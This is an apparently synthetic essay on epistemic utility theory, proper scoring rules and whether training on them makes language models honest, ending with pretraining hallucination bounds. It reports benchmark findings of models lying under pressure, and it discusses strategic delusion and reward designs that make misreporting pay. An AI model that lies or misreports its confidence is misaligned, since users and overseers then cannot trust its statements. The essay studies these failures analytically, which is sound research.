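# Epistemic utility theory as a foundation for training language models to be honest

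## What is epistemic utility theory, and what would it mean for a language model to be honest?

Epistemic utility theory is a branch of epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and belief. It derives rules for what to believe from measures of how well beliefs represent the world. Engineers use some of the same measures to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The theory's results may therefore be relevant to whether such training leads a model to report what it believes.

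Epistemic utility theory takes its method from decision theory. To work out whether someone should carry an umbrella, a decision theorist lists the possible states of the world (rain, no rain), puts a value on each outcome, and applies a general rule, such as never choosing an option that does worse than another whatever the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that epistemic utility theory keeps the same states of the world and general rules. The options are now states of belief, and their value is purely epistemic, so being comforting or profitable doesn't count in a belief's favor.

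Suppose that believing a truth earns R points and believing a falsehood loses W points, with W larger than R. Someone who believes two statements that cannot both be true scores R − W at best and −2W at worst, both below zero. Believing neither scores zero, so suspending judgment is better whichever statements are true. A rule of consistency therefore follows solely from valuing truth and disliking error more strongly.

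Much of the field studies credences rather than plain beliefs. A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who is 70% sure of having switched off the gas has credence 0.7. Many defenders of the theory hold that accuracy is the only basic epistemic value, which is why the theory is also called accuracy-first epistemology. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to the statement's truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. These defenders try to show from accuracy alone that credences should obey the laws of probability, among other things.

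### Scoring a probability

Measuring accuracy takes a scoring rule, a function that grades a probability once the truth comes out. Two rules turn up everywhere. Write x for the probability that someone gives to a statement. As losses, where lower is better, they are:

- Brier score: (1 − x)² if the statement is true, x² if it is false
- Log score: −ln x if the statement is true, −ln(1 − x) if it is false

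The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability and the truth value. The loss for a set of credences is the sum of the separate losses. The log score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and the loss is infinite if that probability was 0. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, recommends the log score where the difference between a very low and an extremely low probability matters.

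Squaring the distance may look like a needless complication. But the plain distance goes badly wrong. Take a model with credence 0.7 in some statement, and work out the loss it should expect, by its own lights, from various reports:

| Report | Expected Brier loss | Expected absolute distance | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
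| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

If a forecaster's credence in a statement is 0.7, reporting 0.7 under the Brier score gives a 70% chance of losing 0.09 and a 30% chance of losing 0.49, for an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting 1 gives no loss if the statement is true and a loss of 1 if it is false, so the expected loss is 0.30. Under absolute distance, reporting 1 still has an expected loss of 0.30, but the sincere report has a higher one, 0.42, and the expected loss keeps falling as the report rises to 1. To minimize expected loss under this rule, a forecaster should round every credence above one half up to 1.

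Under the Brier score, reporting one's actual credence minimizes expected loss. For credence p and report x, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + (x − p)². The first term comes from uncertainty and does not depend on the report. The second comes from reporting something other than p, and is zero only when x = p.

A scoring rule with this property is strictly proper. Under such a rule, a forecaster whose probability is p expects a better score from reporting p than from reporting anything else. A weaker test would require only that no other report has a better expected score. As Neyman points out, a rule that gives every forecaster zero would pass that test, even though lying does as well under it as sincerity.

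### One formula, three jobs

People have put these formulas to three uses, and the guarantee of strict propriety means something different in each.

Epistemologists score the credence itself, not a report of it, so there is no statement that could misrepresent the belief. If the scoring rule is strictly proper, someone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects them to be more accurate than any particular alternative, and so has no accuracy-based reason to switch.

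Economists and statisticians wanted to pay for forecasts, and John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote about the problem in 1956 using a weatherman as his example. In a later letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the first problem was to motivate the weatherman to give "his actual subjective probabilities", which constrains the payment rule. A separate problem was getting him to carry out the experiments his client would have wanted. McCarthy's solution was in effect to sell him the business and make a fair side bet on the weather. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage gave the general recipe for payment rules that elicit sincere reports: every strictly convex function of the forecast probabilities generates one, so there are infinitely many.

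Neyman shows how a naive payment can reward misreporting. A forecaster believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%, and she is paid whatever probability she gave to the weather that occurs. Reporting her actual beliefs earns her 0.54 on average, while claiming to be certain of sun earns her 0.70. A strictly proper payment removes this incentive to exaggerate, provided that she cares only about maximising her expected payment. If she dislikes risk, a Brier payment on a yes/no question will pull her reports towards 50%. If she has another interest in what she forecasts, such as a brother who sells umbrellas, she may also do better by misreporting.

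A payoff function can be used to keep a forecaster honest or to evaluate the forecaster, and these purposes can conflict even when the forecaster is cooperative. The statistician Robert Winkler showed that no payoff function except the logarithmic one can serve both purposes, because the forecaster and the user of the forecast are in different situations.

The third use is in machine learning, where engineers run a model on data, compute the loss, and let an algorithm adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) in whatever direction would have lowered that loss. Nobody pays the model, and it does not need to want anything. If a certain kind of statement is true 70% of the time, strict propriety guarantees that the output with the lowest average loss is 0.7. It does not guarantee that anything inside the model amounts to a credence of 0.7, or that the output comes from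 such a credence. The weatherman had a belief before anyone offered him money, whereas training shapes both the model's report and any belief it may have.

### Honesty, truthfulness and calibration

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish honesty from truthfulness in AI systems, though ordinary speech treats the two as much the same. A system is truthful if what it states is true, honest if it believes what it states, and undeluded if what it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs may state falsehoods, just as a company spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that her colleagues know to be false. Evans and colleagues also see a perverse incentive in requiring honesty, because a system that gains from stating a falsehood can stay honest by coming to believe it. They call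 this strategic delusion, and it is one reason they prefer to hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness.

Honesty has the large advantage of always being attainable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system with limited knowledge cannot be right about everything but can always give its best guess. The paper defines an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable, given what it has observed. This standard is rather thin, because a model that gives a probability of 0.4 to one answer and 0.3 to each of two others would count as honest when it flatly asserts the first. Scoring rules make possible a stricter standard, under which the model must also express how confident it is in what it says.

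Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the claims that a forecaster gives 70%, 70% are true. Researchers usually summarise it as expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

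A model that gives two hundred answers at 90% and gets 120 of them right has a gap of 0.3 in that bin.

A system can have any one of honesty, truthfulness and calibration without the other two. A model that learned medicine from a bad textbook might accurately report its beliefs, and its 90% confidence in them, when only 40% of what it says is true. That model is honest but neither truthful nor calibrated. Another model might believe the wrong answer to every question on a yes/no quiz and, to mislead, give the opposite of what it believes. Its answers would all be correct, so it would be truthful but dishonest. If it stated 60% confidence in each answer, it would also be badly underconfident.

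A model can easily be calibrated without meeting the other requirements of honesty. Suppose it has credence 0.95 in half the statements on a long list and 0.05 in the other half, and these credences match the frequencies. It asserts every statement but reports 50% confidence in each. Since half the statements are true, its calibration error is zero, even though half its assertions are false and it has hidden nearly everything it knows. A strictly proper score penalizes these reports. Their Brier loss is 0.25 per statement, compared with an average of 0.0475 for sincere reports.

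Researchers find similar gaps in real models. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested 30 models on 1,500 scenarios, each built around a checkable fact. They asked each model about the fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. They also asked while pressuring the model to say something else, and counted an answer that contradicted its belief as a lie. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 27%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Those models are now old, so we can infer little about current ones from these rates. The separation of honesty from accuracy holds up better, although the test's measure of belief is itself only what the model reports when it isn't under pressure.

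Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, do not rely on the concept of belief. They asked a panel of models 3,000 questions about invented entities, events after the training data ended, very obscure facts, and values missing from a supplied document, all at or beyond the edge of what a model could know. They recorded how often each model held back or hedged. In a separate turn, they asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 and compared it with correctness wherever the model had answered without qualification. Across the 14 models they analysed, those that held back more were not reliably better calibrated. Fourteen models is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to treat a calibration score as a measure of honesty.

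### How developers train a language model

Developers train a modern language model in stages, and what counts as a good score changes along the way.

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. This is the log score, applied to a question with many thousands of possible answers. Engineers call it the cross-entropy loss. The blog post *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* explains that, for someone with belief p who reports r, the expected log score is minus the cross-entropy of p and r, and that this score is highest when r equals p. So pretraining uses a strictly proper score, but applies it to predictions about text.

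In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model on them, usually with the same loss. The model learns to continue a request as a good assistant would.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of answers instead of example answers. People compare answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, and software checks the result or runs the code. In the simplest version, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, however confident the model was.

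*Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that these training stages may determine whether a model has beliefs at all. A belief is defective if it is false, but an internal state of a model that has only been pretrained is defective only if it predicts the text badly. So even a state that represents the world is arguably not a belief. Fine-tuning that rewards truthfulness can change the standard, so that the states can become beliefs. This is awkward for anyone who hopes the log score will make models honest, because pretraining, the stage that uses it most plainly, would leave the model with no beliefs to report. Evans and colleagues would instead ascribe to a system whatever beliefs predict its behaviour where it acts competently and correspond to the computations that cause that behaviour. A pretrained model could have beliefs by that test, whatever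 its training was for.

### From a proper score to an honest model

A simple argument connects epistemic utility theory to honesty. Under a strictly proper score, a model gets the best expected score, calculated from its own credences, only by reporting those credences. Training pushes the model towards the best score, so a model trained on a strictly proper score will report what it believes.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) defends a similar conclusion for Scientist AI, a proposed predictor that is not an agent. It argues that training the system to approximate the Bayesian posterior (the probabilities that result from updating prior ones on the evidence) encourages accuracy and honesty. The proposal also requires training data that distinguish established facts from things people merely say, because the system could otherwise score well by imitating people.

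The simple argument makes several assumptions. The model must have credences about the world and not just about text, and developers must use a strictly proper score in the training stages that shape its answers. The grader must score those answers against the truth, and the model's report must not affect the outcome. The phrase "by a model's own lights" also raises a difficulty, because a paid forecaster consults a belief and then picks a report, whereas a training algorithm reinforces whatever produced outputs that scored well. Friedl and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for true answers may still behave dishonestly outside the situations it was trained on. If reporting one's credence earns the best expected score, does training on that score produce an honest model?

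## What do the accuracy arguments prove about rational belief?

The argument that training with a proper score makes a model honest gets much of its appeal from a group of theorems about belief. These theorems assume that strictly proper scores measure accuracy. They imply that anyone who cares only about accuracy should have credences that obey the axioms of probability, plan to revise them by one particular rule on new evidence, and expect them to be more accurate than any particular alternative. The mathematics is secure, but the assumption is controversial. Even if it is correct, a conclusion about what someone ought to believe doesn't establish what a trained model will report.

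### Accuracy dominance

Suppose a farmer has credence 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will not. These credences are incoherent because the axioms of probability require credences in a statement and its negation to add up to 1, and hers add up to 1.2. Some coherent pair of credences would also be more accurate than hers whether or not it rains.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Brier loss if it rains | Brier loss if it does not |
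|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 do better than hers by 0.02 in both cases, so they are said to accuracy-dominate hers. She can work this out without learning anything about the weather.

To see why, put the credence in rain on the horizontal axis of a graph and the credence in no rain on the vertical axis, so that the farmer's state is the point (0.7, 0.5). The truth is the point (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it does not. Coherent pairs add up to 1, so they form the straight line between those two points. The farmer's Brier loss is her squared distance from whichever point is the truth. The coherent pair nearest to hers is (0.6, 0.4), where a perpendicular from her point meets the line. Her point, the foot of the perpendicular and the truth are therefore the corners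 of a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras's theorem gives:

her loss = loss at the foot of the perpendicular + squared length of the perpendicular

The squared length of the perpendicular is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Moving to its foot reduces her squared distance from the truth by 0.02, whether the truth is (1, 0) or (0, 1).

The same proof works for any finite number of statements. Each possible world can be written as a list of ones and zeros, and the coherent credences are the weighted averages of those lists. They fill a solid without dents whose corners are the possible worlds. Incoherent credences lie outside the solid, and exactly one point in it is nearest to them. At that point, the line back to the incoherent credences and the line to any corner meet at 90 degrees or more, since otherwise a small step towards the corner would reach a nearer point. In every possible world, moving to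 the nearest point therefore reduces the squared distance from the truth by at least the squared distance moved.

Coherent credences have no such weakness. Strict propriety implies that someone with coherent credences expects every alternative to do worse than her own. If some alternative did at least as well as hers in every possible world, she would have to expect it to do at least as well, so no such alternative exists.

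The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved the result for the Brier score, and in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used dominance to argue that rational credences obey the probability axioms. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd and colleagues extended the theorem to all continuous, strictly proper scores that add up the losses on separate statements. Each such score has its own measure of dissimilarity, which replaces squared distance in the proof, as *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) explains. Later proofs dropped the requirement that losses add up, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) examines how weak a condition could replace continuity.

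The theorem yields a rule about belief only when combined with a principle of choice. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, it is irrational to choose an option if another option dominates it, meaning that the other is better in every possible world, and nothing dominates that other option. The last condition matters because, if every option were dominated, choosing a dominated one would not be a fault. The principle is also plausible only where holding a credence in a claim does not affect whether the claim is true.

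The coherent credences closest to an incoherent pair can depend on the score. Under the log score, the coherent pair closest to the farmer's is about 0.604 and 0.396. The difference doesn't matter in her case, because 0.6 and 0.4 also dominate her credences under the log score. But the philosopher Aaron Bronfman pointed out that in some cases the credences that dominate under one legitimate score might do very badly under another, and someone who saw this could reasonably keep their original credences. This objection doesn't apply to a model in training, because its developers have chosen one score.

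A more serious objection concerns evidence. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine someone who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. Her credence in heads is 0.7, as it should be, but her credence in tails is 0.6. Lowering the second number to 0.3 would make her credences coherent, but the new pair wouldn't dominate the old one, because if the coin lands tails, the new pair's Brier loss is 0.98 and the old pair's is 0.65. Every pair that does dominate hers has a credence in heads other than 0.7, and so conflicts with what she knows about the coin.

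A related theorem helps when the evidence is about chances. *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (Pettigrew 2021) compares credences by their expected accuracy according to each chance function that the evidence leaves open. If an urn holds either one blue ball and three orange ones or the reverse, the credence in drawing blue should lie between a quarter and three quarters. For the trick coin, with its known chance of 0.7, the sensible repair to credences of 0.7 and 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.42, compared with 0.51 for the original credences.

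Most evidence doesn't come as a list of chances, though. Someone who is 99% confident that the Earth is flat and 1% confident that it isn't breaks no axiom of probability, and no other credences dominate hers. A developer can easily test whether a model's reports are coherent, and the test exposes some bad reports before anybody knows the truth. It can't show that the remaining reports are well founded or sincere. A model with credences of 0.9 in a claim and 0.1 in its negation could pass the test by reporting 0.6 and 0.4.

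The theorem also assumes a fixed set of questions. If the farmer had credence 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, her summed Brier loss would be 0.5 whatever the weather. She could reduce it to 0.25 just by giving up her opinion about "no rain". Averaging the losses doesn't solve the problem, because she could then do better still by having an opinion only about a tautology. Pérez Carballo (2023), in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*, points out that a forecaster who can choose how finely to divide the possibilities has a similar incentive to leave things out. In the extreme case, she reports only that there will be some weather tomorrow and loses nothing. To remove the problem entirely, a measure of epistemic value would have to make everyone expect to do better with her own credences than with any others on any set of questions, and Pérez Carballo proves that no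 reasonable measure does this.

### Updating on evidence

In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace used expected accuracy to argue for conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Someone who follows the rule and learns E sets her new credence in each statement to her old credence that the statement and E are both true, divided by her old credence in E.

Suppose the farmer now has a coherent credence of 0.6 in rain and is about to look at a barometer. She assigns probability 0.6 to a low reading and 0.4 to a high one. Her credence in rain is 0.8 conditional on a low reading and 0.3 conditional on a high one. Before she looks, she can compare plans by the Brier loss she expects from each on the question of rain.

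| Plan | Credence after a low reading | Credence after a high reading | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the barometer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Conditionalize | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Treat the barometer as infallible | 1 | 0 | 0.24 |

Treating the barometer as infallible is no better than ignoring it. Conditionalization has the lowest expected loss because a plan's expected loss is a weighted sum with one term for each reading, and each term can be minimized separately. Given a low reading, rain has probability 0.8, so by strict propriety a credence of 0.8 has the lowest expected loss. The same reasoning gives 0.3 for a high reading. Training on many prompts has the same structure, so average loss is lowest when the model gives, for each prompt, the probability conditional on that prompt.

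A plan to be certain of rain if it rains, and certain of no rain if it does not, would have an expected loss of zero. As Carr explains in *A modesty proposal* (2019), Greaves and Wallace exclude such a plan by requiring plans to prescribe the same credences whenever the evidence is the same. They also assume that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will be true.

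Miriam Schoenfield showed that without that second assumption, the most accurate plan is to conditionalize on the fact that one received the evidence, which can differ from conditionalizing on the evidence itself. The Monty Hall puzzle is a familiar example. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door to reveal a goat. If she conditionalizes only on there being a goat behind that door, her credence that she picked the prize rises to one half. If she conditionalizes on the host's having shown her that goat, it stays at one third, which is correct if the host chooses at random whenever he has a choice.

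Greaves and Wallace's result is about plans made before the evidence arrives. Someone can make the best plan and then fail to follow it. Other philosophers have argued separately that she should still conditionalize when the evidence arrives.

### Immodesty

David Lewis introduced immodesty in 1971 with an analogy about consumer magazines, to which *Guesswork* (Horowitz 2026) adds the example of toasters. *Consumer Reports* recommends one toaster, but in its review of consumer magazines it recommends *Consumer Bulletin* over itself. *Consumer Bulletin* recommends a different toaster, so a reader who trusts *Consumer Reports* gets conflicting advice from it. Lewis thought a method of forming beliefs would be untrustworthy in the same way if it rated a rival as more accurate: "if you really did trust your original method, you should take its advice".

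Immodesty is compatible with a good deal of humility. The farmer can think that a meteorologist's credences, whatever they are, will be more accurate than her own. But she can't rationally keep her credence of 0.6 while thinking that a particular alternative, such as 0.8, will be more accurate, at least if accuracy is all she cares about.

Carr calls doubt about whether one is rational "modesty", and describes a case in which such doubt seems reasonable. Jane has credence 0.5 in some hypothesis. A reliable friend tells her that her tea almost certainly contained agnosticillin, an imaginary drug that makes people's credences too high or too low for their evidence without their noticing. The tea was clean, but she has no way to know that. Jane should doubt that 0.5 is the right response to her evidence. But she has no more reason to think it too low than too high, so she has no better credence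 to move to, which makes her immodest in Lewis's sense even though she is modest in Carr's.

Carr argues that accuracy-first epistemology has trouble allowing for Jane's doubt. If ideally rational people know how to measure accuracy and which decision rules are correct, they can work out which starting credences and updating plans are rational. Carr thinks that a different account of the options could make room for uncertainty about what one's evidence is, but that there may be no way to make room for uncertainty about starting credences and updating plans. This matters for honesty because a helpful answer would often include Jane's kind of doubt. A rule that scores only the model's credence in the hypothesis gives the same score to a 0.5 that rests on good evidence and a 0.5 that the model has reason to distrust.

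It's also debatable whether one's own credences must look uniquely best, or only as good as any others. Horowitz defends the stronger view, arguing that a person who regarded two credences as equally accurate could switch between them at will without new evidence, and that some credence in between ought to look better than either. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, reply that an equally good alternative is no reason to distrust one's own credence. The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because Catrin Campbell-Moore and Ben Levinstein proved that the weaker requirement implies the stronger one for scores that add up across statements and always improve as a credence gets closer to the truth.

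### Must a measure of accuracy be strictly proper?

If inaccuracy were measured as absolute distance from the truth, the argument against the farmer would fail. Her credences of 0.7 and 0.5 would have a total inaccuracy of 0.8 if it rained and 1.2 if it did not, and so would credences of 0.6 and 0.4. With three statements, this measure can even favor incoherent credences over coherent ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* considers three statements of which exactly one is true, such as "A will win", "B will win" and "C will win" in a three-way election. Credences of one third in each are coherent and have a total inaccuracy of 4/3 whoever wins. Credences of zero in each are absurd, since somebody has to win, but their total inaccuracy is only 1. The absurd credences therefore dominate the coherent ones, so defenders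 of the theorem need a reason to reject this measure.

In 2009, Joyce argued from immodesty that every legitimate measure of accuracy is strictly proper. For any coherent set of credences, someone could learn that the objective chances are exactly those numbers, as with a die she knows to be fair. She should then adopt the chances as her credences and keep them until she learns more. Under a measure that isn't strictly proper, some coherent credences would make an alternative look at least as good, so someone who held them could switch without new evidence, which would be irrational.

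Critics reply that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. Joyce protects coherent credences from looking bad by their own lights, and the dominance theorem then uses that protection to condemn incoherent ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the worry with a mischievous god who tells someone that a certain incoherent set of credences is the only rational response to her evidence. By reasoning parallel to Joyce's, that set would deserve protection too. The natural reply is that incoherent credences could never be the rational response, but the dominance argument was meant to establish exactly that. I don't

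 see why rational credences should resemble chances at all, a skeptic might say, and Joyce has little to offer her. Still, the argument isn't strictly circular, because chances obey the probability axioms for reasons that have nothing to do with belief.

Blackwell and Drucker deny that every coherent set of credences could match the known chances. Abraham Lincoln's assassination is in the past, so its chance is now 1, and nobody can learn that it is 0.3. Someone could also coherently give high credence to "it is raining and I have very low credence that it is raining", but no evidence would make that sensible to believe. Alan Hájek raised a related doubt about statements that may have no chances at all, and the doubt extends to mathematics and ethics. People mostly ask language models about settled facts, where the argument from chances is weakest.

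Blackwell and Drucker also deny that immodesty leads to propriety. A person can be immodest under an improper score if her credences suit it. Under absolute distance, for example, someone who is certain of everything expects no other credences to do better. Immodesty rules out certain combinations of credences and values, so a person can satisfy it by changing either.

Blackwell and Drucker add a case in which sticking to one's credences seems wrong. Someone notices that she updated badly last week and wants to switch to the credences she should have had. If she evaluates the switch using her present credences and a strictly proper score, she expects it to make her less accurate, yet switching seems perfectly rational. Defenders of the accuracy arguments can reply that noticing the mistake is new evidence, and that she should conditionalize on it. Blackwell and Drucker answer that she may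 never have considered what to believe if she made such a mistake, in which case she has no conditional credences to use.

Other philosophers have tried to derive strict propriety from more basic features of accuracy. In 1998, Joyce assumed that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is more accurate than either, because "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue". Patrick Maher objected that this reason supports only the weaker claim that the halfway set is no less accurate, which is also true if inaccuracy is measured by absolute distance. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew later derived the Brier score by assuming that inaccuracy depends on ordinary straight-line distance. They gave no reason to prefer this to the distance one would walk along a grid of city streets, which would yield absolute distance instead.

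J. Robert G. Williams and Pettigrew start from a more promising idea, which they take from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose that someone has the same credence in every statement on a list. Williams and Pettigrew propose that her credence should be most accurate when it equals the share of the statements that are true. If a share p is true and her credence is x, her average loss is p times the loss on a truth plus (1 − p) times the loss on a falsehood. This is also the formula for the expected loss of reporting x when one's credence is p. Their condition is therefore close to strict propriety, with frequencies in place of probabilities. A skeptic may feel that it assumes too much, but it fits machine learning well because training also averages losses over many cases.

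Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, argue that valuing accuracy alone can't single out the strictly proper scores. They replace the square in the Brier score with a power of 3/2 or 3. Both new scores improve as a credence moves towards the truth. But for someone who knows that a statement has a 0.7 chance of being true, the credence with the lowest expected loss is about 0.84 under the power of 3/2 and about 0.60 under the power of 3, rather than 0.7. They compare these scores to marking schemes that encourage or discourage guessing, since teachers who all want correct answers can still disagree about how much risk students should take.

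They think that the usual arguments for strict propriety bring in a value other than accuracy, such as coherence, self-trust or calibration. Their example against calibration involves two toadstools, only one of which is edible. Bonnie has credence 0.5 that each is edible, and is perfectly calibrated. Clyde has credence 0.9 for the edible one and 0.2 for the other, and is not calibrated but is much more accurate. This is a reason not to treat calibration as part of accuracy. It is a weaker objection to Williams and Pettigrew, who consider only people with the same credence in every statement, because Clyde's credences differ.

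Horowitz avoids choosing a numerical measure. On her account, credences are accurate insofar as they license true guesses in forced choices between two statements, where a choice counts only if exactly one of the two is true. Credences of 0.6 and 0.8 in rain both license the guess "rain" over "no rain". But when the choice is between "rain" and "heads", for a coin with a 0.7 chance of landing heads, only the credence of 0.8 licenses the guess "rain". Someone about to take an exam with one such question, which nobody knows in advance, should choose to answer it using her own credences, because any others might lead her to a guess that she considers less likely to be true.

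This gives immodesty without any scoring rule, but only for someone with a very rich set of opinions. For any two different credences, they need a further statement whose credence falls between them, such as one about a coin of the right bias. A single credence of 0.8 is not enough. Suppose someone with that credence compares the statement with a rival that has the opposite truth value and a credence drawn at random between 0 and 1, and guesses that the one with the higher credence is true. Given their credence of 0.8, the probability of a true guess is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Raising the credence to 0.9 would increase this to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and raising it to 1 would increase it to 0.8. Certainty is favoured again because the probability of a false guess here equals the expected absolute distance between the credence and the truth value.

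Philosophers who want accuracy to be the only basic epistemic value therefore still lack an uncontested argument for strict propriety. Developers can choose a strictly proper score because they want sincere reports, without claiming that it captures the nature of accuracy. But they do have to choose one. If a developer instead penalizes a model by its error raised to the power of 3/2, a model with a credence of 0.7 gets its best expected score by reporting 0.84.

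### The premises of the argument for honest models

The argument from strict propriety to honest models needs five premises:

1. The model has coherent credences about the world.
2. The score is strictly proper, and nothing else in the reward depends on the report.
3. The report does not change the outcome.
4. The scorer knows the truth.
5. The trained model reports by its own credences.

The first four premises imply that reporting its credence gives the model the best expected score, as calculated from its own credences. With the fifth, it follows that the model actually reports its credence.

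Premise 1 includes coherence because strict propriety guarantees that forecasters expect to do best by reporting their actual credences only if those credences are coherent. The farmer's credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain are incoherent. If she weights the possible losses by those credences, her expected Brier loss from reporting x for rain is 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.5x². This is lowest when x is about 0.58, so she expects to do better by reporting 0.58 than by reporting her actual credence of 0.7.

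A small addition to the reward can make Premise 2 fail. Suppose a model's reward is the negative of its Brier loss plus a bonus of 0.2x for sounding confident, where x is its report. If its credence is p, its best report is p + 0.1, as long as that is no more than 1. A model with a credence of 0.7 would therefore do best to report 0.8, even though the Brier score itself is strictly proper.

Premise 3 excludes cases where the model could improve its score by making its report come true.

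Premise 4 matters because a score rewards agreement with whatever the scorer treats as the truth. If a model has credence 0.2 in a statement but gives probability 0.9 to the scorer marking it true, it gets the best expected score by reporting 0.9. The score is still strictly proper, but it elicits the model's forecast of the scorer's verdict rather than its own credence in the statement.

Premise 5 has no counterpart in the theorems, which compare options from the standpoint of someone who already has credences. In training, the model's credences affect the result only if they help produce the outputs that the algorithm scores.

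## Does pretraining give a language model accurate credences about the world?

Premise 1 is that a language model has coherent credences about the world. If it has any, most of them probably come from pretraining, where the model gets most of its information. Pretraining uses a strictly proper score, but that score measures how well the model predicts text, and a model can predict a text well even when the text is false.

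### What the log score rewards

Consider all the texts that begin with the same words, and let p(t) be the share of them that continue with the token t. A model gives that token the probability q(t). Its expected loss is the cross-entropy:

−Σ p(t) ln q(t) = −Σ p(t) ln p(t) + Σ p(t) ln (p(t) ÷ q(t))

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next token is and does not depend on the model. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text, which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. (The expected Brier loss splits in the same way.) The model with the lowest expected loss therefore gives each token the probability with which writers use it.

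This holds for whole documents too. The probability a model gives to a document is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token given the tokens before it, so the log losses on the tokens add up to the log loss on the document. Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that any such model can therefore be used either to predict text or to write it, although people want different things from a predictor and a writer.

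Suppose that, of the texts that begin "Seen from the Moon with the naked eye, the Great Wall of China is", 80% continue with "visible" and 20% with "invisible". The wall is in fact invisible from the Moon.

| Model | Probability of "visible" | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the text | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Almost certain of the falsehood | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Almost certain of the truth | 0.05 | 2.41 |

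The model that is almost certain of the truth scores worst by a wide margin. The score is working as it should, since it is strictly proper for predicting what people write. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would only bring the model's probability closer to 0.8.

A model can lower its expected loss by inferring who is writing. Suppose seven eighths of the texts are popular ones, 90% of which say "visible", and the rest are by astronomers, 10% of whom say "visible". A model that can tell the two apart and gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.33 instead of 0.50. Representing the facts about the wall might be an efficient way to predict the astronomers. Even then, the model's probability for "visible" is a forecast of the writer's next word. In the terms of Premise 4, the scorer is the writer, who is wrong in most of these texts.

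### Errors from error-free text

Kalai and Vempala prove that a well-fitted model would still produce falsehoods even if developers pretrained it only on true statements.

Kalai and Vempala imagine a collection of documents in which each document contains at most one "factoid" and every factoid is true. The factoids are arbitrary, in that no rule would let anyone work out whether an unfamiliar one is true. One example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A model that was good at predicting such sentences could save people some typing on their phones, but nearly all the ones it wrote itself would be false.

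Some true factoids will be missing from the training documents. Statisticians estimate how often these would appear in new documents from the share of training facts that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 30% of the facts appear only once, roughly 30% of the facts in new documents will be missing from the training documents. A calibrated model assigns about that much probability to factoids missing from the training documents. It can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

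For n training documents, the simplest version of the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

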